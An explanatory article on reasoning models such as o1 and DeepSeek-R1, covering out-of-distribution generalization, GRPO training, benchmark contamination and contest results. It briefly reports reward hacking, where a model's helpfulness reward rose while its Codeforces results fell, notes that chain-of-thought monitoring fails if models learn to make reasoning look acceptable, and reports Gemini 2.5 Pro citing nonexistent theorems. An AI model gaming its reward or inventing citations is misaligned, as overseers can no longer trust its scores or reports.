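# Long chain-of-thought reasoning models and how far they generalize beyond their training data

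## Reasoning models and what generalization out of distribution means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, the model sets out steps, checks some of them and often drops one approach for another. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, made the method famous, and by 2026 most leading models worked this way. They are very strong in mathematics, programming and science. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports nine solutions so far to problems in a collection of open mathematical problems kept by the research group Epoch AI, four found by AI alone and five by people and AI working together.

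Many experiments, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, have nevertheless found that accuracy drops sharply when a problem differs from a model's training data. Researchers discuss this as a question of generalization. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) define good generalization roughly as the ability to apply knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. They reviewed 449 papers that test for it and concluded that the field had no real agreement on which kind of generalization matters or how to measure it.

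### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. In pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective weights every token equally, regardless of quality. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal but only continues text, so it may well respond to an exam question with more exam questions.

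Further training makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes those with a higher score, called a reward, more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check to set the reward, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running code against tests. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that responses grew steadily longer during such training, although the reward covered only the correctness of the answer and the layout of the response. It used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question.

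Researchers had models write out their steps before reasoning models existed. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got existing models to do this without extra training by putting a few worked examples before the question. With eight examples, Google's PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, though the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which was trained to reason in steps rather than prompted to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. DeepSeek released R1 and published its own method in January 2025. By October of that year, State of AI's *2025 report launch* (2025) described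 reasoning as the centre of AI progress and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as credible open-weight alternatives, meaning models that anyone can download.

The content of a chain of thought matters, not just the extra computation that comes with each token. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 by having LaMDA, another Google model, write only a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. The model did about as well as it did with no chain of thought. The experiment used prompting alone.

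### Counting successes

Researchers measure these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and a score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. Under majority voting, the model makes many attempts and submits its most common final answer. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, o1 scored 74% on pass@1 and 83% with majority voting over 64 attempts.

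A model can score much higher on pass@k than on majority voting. Suppose it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten on average. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But if the failed attempts mostly agree on the same wrong answer, that answer will nearly always win the vote. Pass@k measures whether the model can find a solution within k attempts, but someone still has to identify the correct one, whereas majority voting selects an answer without an answer key.

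### What counts as a shift

A model's training distribution is the kinds of problems in its training data and how often each occurs. Hupkes and colleagues recount that for decades, researchers tested language programs by randomly splitting one collection of examples into a training part and a test part. Such a test is in distribution. It detects a model that has only memorized its examples, but it can miss one that relies on a pattern specific to that collection. A test is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in some stated respect.

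Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure the difference with total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. It is half the sum, over all possible items, of the gap between how often each item occurs in training and how often it occurs in the test. If training is 90% addition and 10% multiplication, and the test is half and half, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. They then derive an upper bound on the expected test error, which is the sum of the average error on the training examples, a term proportional to the distance, and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

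The bound is only an upper limit. When the distance is large, it guarantees nothing, though the model may still do well. The measure also doesn't separate differences that matter from those that don't. If every training problem is about a man called Roger and every test problem is the same sum about a woman called Maria, no problem occurs in both sets, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

So it helps to describe in words what has changed. Five kinds of shift cover most experiments on reasoning models. The examples of size, combination and strategy below come from *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues that generates matched training and test problems from 40 templates. The cafeteria example comes from Wei and colleagues.

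| What changes | Familiar problem | Shifted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or numbers | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | A bakery has 31 eggs, uses 14 and buys 5. How many are left? |
| Size | Count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. | Do the same for a regular dodecagon. |
| Combination of skills | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers. Separately, find the roots of a polynomial. | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. |
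| Strategy | Count the five-letter words in a supply of three c's, two a's and two t's. | Count the n-letter words in a supply of n−1 c's, n−1 a's and n−1 b's. |
| Subject | Solve an equation. | Decide whether a contract is binding. |

In the polynomial example, x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 factors into (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1), and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4 factors into (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x^2 + 1. A model that can factor polynomials and find common factors of integers already has both skills, but has to combine them to solve this problem.

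The word-counting problem is more demanding. The familiar version can be solved by cases: words with three c's, then two, then one, and so on. For a general n, the number of cases is not fixed. A shorter method is to start with the 3^n words that an unlimited supply of letters would allow and subtract the three that the actual supply rules out, which are the words that repeat a single letter throughout. The answer is 3^n − 3. Nothing in the case-by-case method suggests counting too many words and then subtracting.

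These kinds of change overlap. A familiar problem can become so large that the old method takes too many steps to be practical, and solving it then requires a different strategy. A new subject often brings new vocabulary, and accuracy can fall abruptly when text moves to another language or to highly specialized jargon, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

### Why the label is hard to verify

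Calling a problem out of distribution is a claim about a model's training data, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Hupkes and colleagues call the shift in such studies "assumed", because the experimenters presume a difference that they cannot check.

Even when training data is public, it is hard to tell which test problems are new to a model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, all of which its developers had released. Developers usually screen for contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies of them in training data, by looking for shared runs of text. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead, and had a second language model judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve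 the test item. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in their CodeForces set. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does this under another name, using a different method. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and since they searched only 1% of the pre-training text, the true overlap is probably larger.

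Researchers have three ways around the problem. One is to train a model on data they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. For a small model trained on nothing else, a story with typos is out of distribution almost by construction. Zhao and colleagues use artificial data, made by applying two basic operations to strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. They train models on some sequences of operations and test them on others.

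Experiments like these can establish causes, because the experimenter can add or remove one kind of example and observe the effect. They cannot show how a far larger model with broad pre-training would behave. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned only from letter strings. Sun and colleagues instead fine-tune existing Qwen models on known problems. The test problems meant to be new are then certain to differ from the fine-tuning data, but they may well appear in Qwen's pre-training data, which is not public.

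Another way is to alter a known problem, which works even when the developer hasn't disclosed the model's training data. The experimenter changes the names, the numbers or a condition and compares accuracy on the two versions. If accuracy falls when the difficulty is unchanged, the model was relying on something specific to the original, perhaps on having seen it. Equal accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could come from a general method or from training data full of similar variants. Accuracy can also fall because larger numbers require longer arithmetic, or because a careless edit made the problem ambiguous or impossible.

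The remaining way is to use problems written after the model's training ended. DeepSeek tested R1 on programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench dated August 2024 to January 2025, and such dates let a reader check whether problems were published after a model's training cutoff. A late enough date makes it very unlikely that the training data contains a verbatim copy, but the problem may still resemble ones the model trained on. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half as well. It did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance there. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. A new exam in a long-running series is similar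 to the other half of MuSR, since its problems resemble earlier ones the model may have trained on. New problems also stop being useful for this kind of test once they enter the training data of later models.

### Three claims of different strength

Papers in this field often conflate three claims: that a model fails on some problems that differ from its training data, that it does worse on them than on familiar ones, and that it does not reason at all.

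To show that a shift away from the training data itself lowers a model's accuracy, an experiment has to compare familiar and shifted problems of equal difficulty. A single test can show only that the model fails on some shifted problems, as any mathematician would. For example, a dodecagon has more rectangles to count than an octagon, so people would also make more mistakes on it. If a model does worse on the dodecagon, only the part of the drop that the extra work doesn't explain can be attributed to unfamiliarity.

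To conclude from test results that models do not reason, one also needs a premise about what reasoning is. Zhao and colleagues measure how well chains of thought work and report that they succeed on or near the training distribution but break down under moderate shifts. They suggest that apparent reasoning can therefore be a mirage, produced from memorized or interpolated patterns rather than logical inference. This interpretation assumes that a system that has truly learned a task should be able to do it in settings unlike its training, an assumption Hupkes and colleagues find behind a whole class of studies. The assumption is reasonable, but systems can meet it to different degrees. Someone who multiplies two-digit numbers in their head and gets lost at six digits is not necessarily reciting a table. Similarly, if a model's score falls from 90% on familiar problems to 60% on shifted ones,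 we still need to explain how it solves that 60%.

High scores do not refute the claim either, because a model could do very well with little general method if its training data included a close variant of every test problem. Checking whether the steps are correct and whether the answer follows from them gives better evidence. In an early check of this kind, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. These were ordinary school problems, not deliberately chosen to differ from the training data.

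## How long chain-of-thought models are trained

Whether a problem is out of distribution depends on a model's training data, and DeepSeek has published much more about its training data than OpenAI has. Before R1, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. It then used R1-Zero's outputs to help build R1.

### The starting model and the reward

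R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek took the text from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add any written by AI. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, the company acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. The pages also contained a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so the model had already trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

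A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put every question inside a template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks and then answers, with separate tags around the thinking and the answer. DeepSeek left out advice on how to think, such as an instruction to check the work, to see what the training would produce without it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the template on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of their six base models to answer a question instead of continuing it, but it answered more often with the template.

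Automatic checks of the answer and the format determined the reward. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its thinking between the designated tags.

DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers, because during long training a model tends to find answers that such a network scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with a network it had trained to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces fell.

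### One training step

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. After a program had scored them, GRPO changed the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ) ]

Its three ingredients are:

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log[π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q)] − 1

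| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | A training question |
| G | The number of answers per question, here 16 |
| oᵢ | Answer number i, including its chain of thought |
| rᵢ | The reward for answer i |
| θ, π_θ | The model's parameters, and the probability that the model now gives to an answer |
| π_old | The probability that the model gave to the answer when it wrote it |
| ρᵢ | The ratio of the new probability to the old one |
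| Aᵢ | The advantage of answer i: how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average |
| clip, ε | A function that holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the number that sets the width of that range |
| π_ref, Dᵢ | The probability under a fixed reference model, and a measure of how far the model has moved from it |
| β | The weight of the penalty for moving away |
| Σᵢ, E | The sum over the group of answers, and the average over questions and sampled groups |

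The advantage determines which answers become more probable. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the other six.

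If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model therefore learns only from questions that it solves some of the time. If it solves a question in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, so the model usually learns nothing from it. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that reinforcement learning can't improve a base model that never reaches a right answer.

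The ratio and the clip limit how far one batch of answers can push the model. DeepSeek makes several updates from each batch, so after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. In a run on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, for example, it generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions. If ε is 0.2, for instance, there is no further gain from making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as probable as before, or a wrong answer less than 0.8 times as probable. Because the formula takes the minimum, changes in the wrong direction still count in full. The penalty Dᵢ is zero when the model and the reference agree and grows as they diverge. In the Qwen run, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long run.

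GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), tries to assign credit more finely by training another network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard with long chains of thought, since the model may later withdraw what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. The main reason to use GRPO is thus that it avoids the extra network and the tuning.

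DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but gave up. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a network to check them made training prone to reward hacking. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore moves in Go, did not work well either, because a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves.

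### What emerged in R1-Zero

In the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version, from January 2025, listed a final score of 71.0%. On MATH, accuracy on easy problems soon reached 90 to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90% over roughly 10,000 steps.

During training, answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model went back over its own reasoning more often. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest such checking, including "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Part of that increase must come from the longer answers. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

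In a famous chain of thought from the middle of training, the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree equation, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek presented this "aha moment" as a sign that the model had learned, without instruction, to reconsider its approach.

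Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers to MATH questions. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more self-checking were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning evidently made an existing behavior more common. Whether it also creates abilities that the base model lacked is disputed, and these results don't settle it.

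They also questioned what the growing length meant. GRPO programs often add up a term for each token in an answer and divide the total by the answer's length, a step that the formula above leaves out. Each token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then gets a weight of −0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Because longer wrong answers are penalized less per token, wrong answers tend to grow. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy held up. Their training runs were far smaller than DeepSeek's, so it is unknown how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers this explains, but longer answers alone are weak evidence of better reasoning.

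How well the method works also depends on the base model, and apparently not only on its size. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no real improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company concluded that the method needs a large model. Yet in another experiment it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Qwen had released this model in August 2024, a month before o1 came out, so it can't have learned its reasoning from o1's outputs. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach a higher level through reinforcement learning if it was first given extra pre-training on mathematics.

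### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. The model was also poor at following instructions about anything other than the problem. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, starting again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and reported AIME results after each.

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
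| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" examples | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% |

The cold-start examples were chains of thought for the model to imitate. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each of thousands of questions several times and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1's use of "I" in its reasoning comes from this stage. According to the *Nature* supplement, the lively style reflects DeepSeek's design and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

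Reinforcement learning then restored most of the accuracy lost in training on the small cold-start set. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered programming performance but made the text easier to read.

The next stage used rejection sampling, in which the model generated several answers to each question and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the combined set. The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mainly improved the model's ability to follow instructions and please users.

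All this did little to improve performance in mathematics. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, with 78.8% compared to R1-Zero's 88.1%.

### Distillation

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. In this process, called distillation, the smaller model, or student, learns by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the larger model's chains of thought and answers. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students. The smallest still scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of training.

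DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME, while distilling R1 into it gave 72.6%. A distilled model is trained on complete solutions, including ones it would hardly ever have found itself, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find a right answer before it can learn from it. Experiments on DeepSeek's distilled models therefore test supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions, and provide less evidence about reinforcement learning.

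In January 2025 the press reported that people at OpenAI suspected R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees at *Nature* that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, according to Elizabeth Gibney's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025). Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published the training data. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out copying but thought that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed copying was unnecessary.

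### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, through which the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. In separate plots, it also showed o1's pass@1 on AIME against training compute and test-time compute. Both curves rise smoothly, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

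A model can use test-time compute for a longer chain of thought or for more attempts. OpenAI used both. On AIME problems, o1's accuracy rose from 74% with one attempt to 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The 362-point score resembles a pass@k result because the contest's judging identified the correct programs.

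More attempts do not make up for short reasoning. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% and averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts barely improved its score, even though 16 attempts use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's single attempt. DeepSeek attributes this to separate attempts being unable to build on one another, whereas a model can go back and correct its mistakes within a single long chain.

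OpenAI did not disclose o1's training algorithm, the problems it trained on or how many there were. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model's thinking. It argued that such monitoring works only if the model is not trained to make its chain of thought look acceptable.

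### What the training problems were

R1's training problems are better known than o1's, at least in outline. The *Nature* supplement lists them by type:

| Type | Number | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix | Code that passes tests |
| Science | 22,000 | A choice among four to eight options |
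| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |
| General requests | 66,000, and 12,000 on harmlessness | Text scored by neural judges |

The mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because a program could not easily check them. Nearly half of the science questions were about chemistry. The logic problems included ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. All the questions were in Chinese or English.

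The proportions shifted in the fine-tuning stage, where 75% of the roughly 805,000 examples were mathematics or code and only 1.3% were science. Most examples contained only one prompt and one response. R1 was not trained to use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long.

Some of R1's known weaknesses match these gaps. It may reason in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese. Its accuracy also falls when the prompt includes worked examples, the technique that first made chains of thought useful in 2022, so DeepSeek advises users to state the problem without them. DeepSeek did not test whether the gaps in training caused these weaknesses, though it suggests that the language problem may come from pre-training text that was mostly Chinese and English.

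DeepSeek tried to keep test problems out of its training data by taking mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023 and removing any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test item. The filter removed about six million pre-training texts in mathematics alone. The company concedes that it misses paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated.

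### How the recipe has changed

Developers of open-weight models have continued to publish their methods. One change is that models now get more training after pre-training. R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, worth $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That was about 5% of the GPU-hours spent on DeepSeek-V3. By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on training after pre-training as on pre-training itself, and results had kept improving as that budget grew, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

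DeepSeek also dropped the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, so the advantage became the reward minus the group's average. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues had criticised the division because it gives extra weight to questions that a model almost always fails or almost always solves. It raises the advantage of a single success among eight answers from 0.875 to 2.65, but that of each of four successes only from 0.5 to 1.00. DeepSeek kept the division by length.

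The training problems changed more than the algorithm. DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 tasks in which the model acts through tools over many steps. Roughly 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 repairing real software. For another 4,417, an AI system built 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and an automatic check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is easy to check even though it is hard to find. DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which makes sense because a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar expansion, with more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments as well as command-line and search tasks.

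Developers have also moved beyond answers that a fixed rule can check. An experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, trained on mathematical proofs, which R1's reinforcement learning had excluded. For other open-ended work, DeepSeek now has a language model grade each answer against a list of criteria. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained does this grading itself, and its grading is also trained with reinforcement learning. The developers report that this method gives very robust scores, but it reintroduces the kind of judge that DeepSeek kept out of R1-Zero's training for fear of reward hacking.

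DeepSeek-V4 combines skills in a new way too. Its developers train separate specialists with GRPO, in mathematics and programming for instance, and then merge more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. R1's students copied finished texts. Here the student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the specialists, by minimising

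L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

In this formula, π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, wᵢ is that specialist's weight, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's on text the student generated. GRPO gives the student one score for a whole answer, whereas this method gives it a target at every token. The final model has three reasoning-effort settings, which the developers created by penalising length to different degrees in training, so anyone reporting a test result for DeepSeek-V4 needs to state the setting.

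Developers train on different mixes of subjects. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists 4.6 million reasoning examples in English and Korean for fine-tuning, of which about 46% concern science and general knowledge, 22% mathematics and 20% code. R1 was not trained to write proofs or search the web, but some of its successors are routinely trained on such tasks, so a failure found in R1 on one of them has to be tested again on newer models.

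## Results in mathematics and science

o1 and R1 became famous largely through their scores on two tests. AIME, the American high-school exam, has problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that call for expert knowledge. Each has four options, so a guesser gets about a quarter right.

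On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems in one attempt and R1 solved 79.8%. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% and R1 scored 71.5%. OpenAI had experts with PhDs take the same test and reported that o1 beat them, though it cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

o1's lead over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond varied a great deal by subject:

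| Subject | GPT-4o, pass@1 | o1, pass@1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

OpenAI did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that physics questions more often require a long calculation, while biology questions more often depend on whether the model has learned a particular fact. Majority voting added nine points on AIME but less than one on GPQA Diamond, and it slightly lowered the biology score. These results fit the explanation, since voting can't correct an error that most attempts share.

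### Old exams and new ones

The 2024 AIME took place months before o1 came out, and its problems and solutions were soon online. A model trained on them could score well from memory. DeepSeek's filtering of R1's training data does not rule this out, because it missed paraphrases.

A natural way to check for contamination is to give models a newer exam. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, nearly all held in 2025. They ran the models available at the time within hours or days of each competition and added later models as they appeared. They also compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of the same exam. Because one year's exam may be harder than the other, they used students' results to correct for difficulty. For example, if students at a certain percentile scored 70% in 2024 and 60%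 in 2025, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 70% in 2024. A much higher 2024 score suggests contamination.

Many models beat this prediction on the 2024 AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, beat it by about 40 points. The margins were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student tournament whose problems are probably rarer in training data.

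The method has two weaknesses: it assumes that a change in difficulty affects students and models alike, and its samples are small. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/120), or 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about seven points either way. Even that interval is too narrow, because four attempts at one problem are not independent. A ten-point excess in a single model therefore proves little. The stronger evidence is that so many models had an excess on AIME, and that HMMT did not show the same pattern.

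Contamination doesn't explain most of the progress, however. If R1's score of 79.8% were 20 points lower, it would still solve about five times as many problems as GPT-4o. HMMT 2025 gives cleaner evidence, since no model released before February 2025 could have trained on it. Models from before September 2024 scored below 10% on it, and scores rose sharply with o1 and its successors.

Even new exams can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found such matches for eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 in HMMT 2025. Most of these problems were easy, so the effect on the results was small.

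### Correct answers and complete proofs

By late 2025, the best public models scored close to the maximum on short-answer contests. GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME 2025 and 88% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of students scored 84% and 67%. GPT-5 came out after both contests, so its training data could have included the problems, which makes its scores less reliable than those of earlier models.

Balunovic and colleagues tested models on two other kinds of problem. Project Euler sets mathematical problems that usually require a program, and the models could run code. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires full proofs, which human experts graded.

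| Model | Four short-answer contests | Project Euler | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 55.0% | 16.0 of 42 points |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 47.5% | 5.0 of 42 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 12.5% | 13.3 of 42 points |

Even within contest mathematics, a high score on short answers was a poor predictor of proof-writing ability. Grok 4 nearly matched GPT-5 on short answers but earned less than a third as many points as GPT-5 for proofs. Many of Grok 4's responses gave a final answer with hardly any justification. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a proof.

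The Olympiad scores also depended on selection. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. A grader who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this step.

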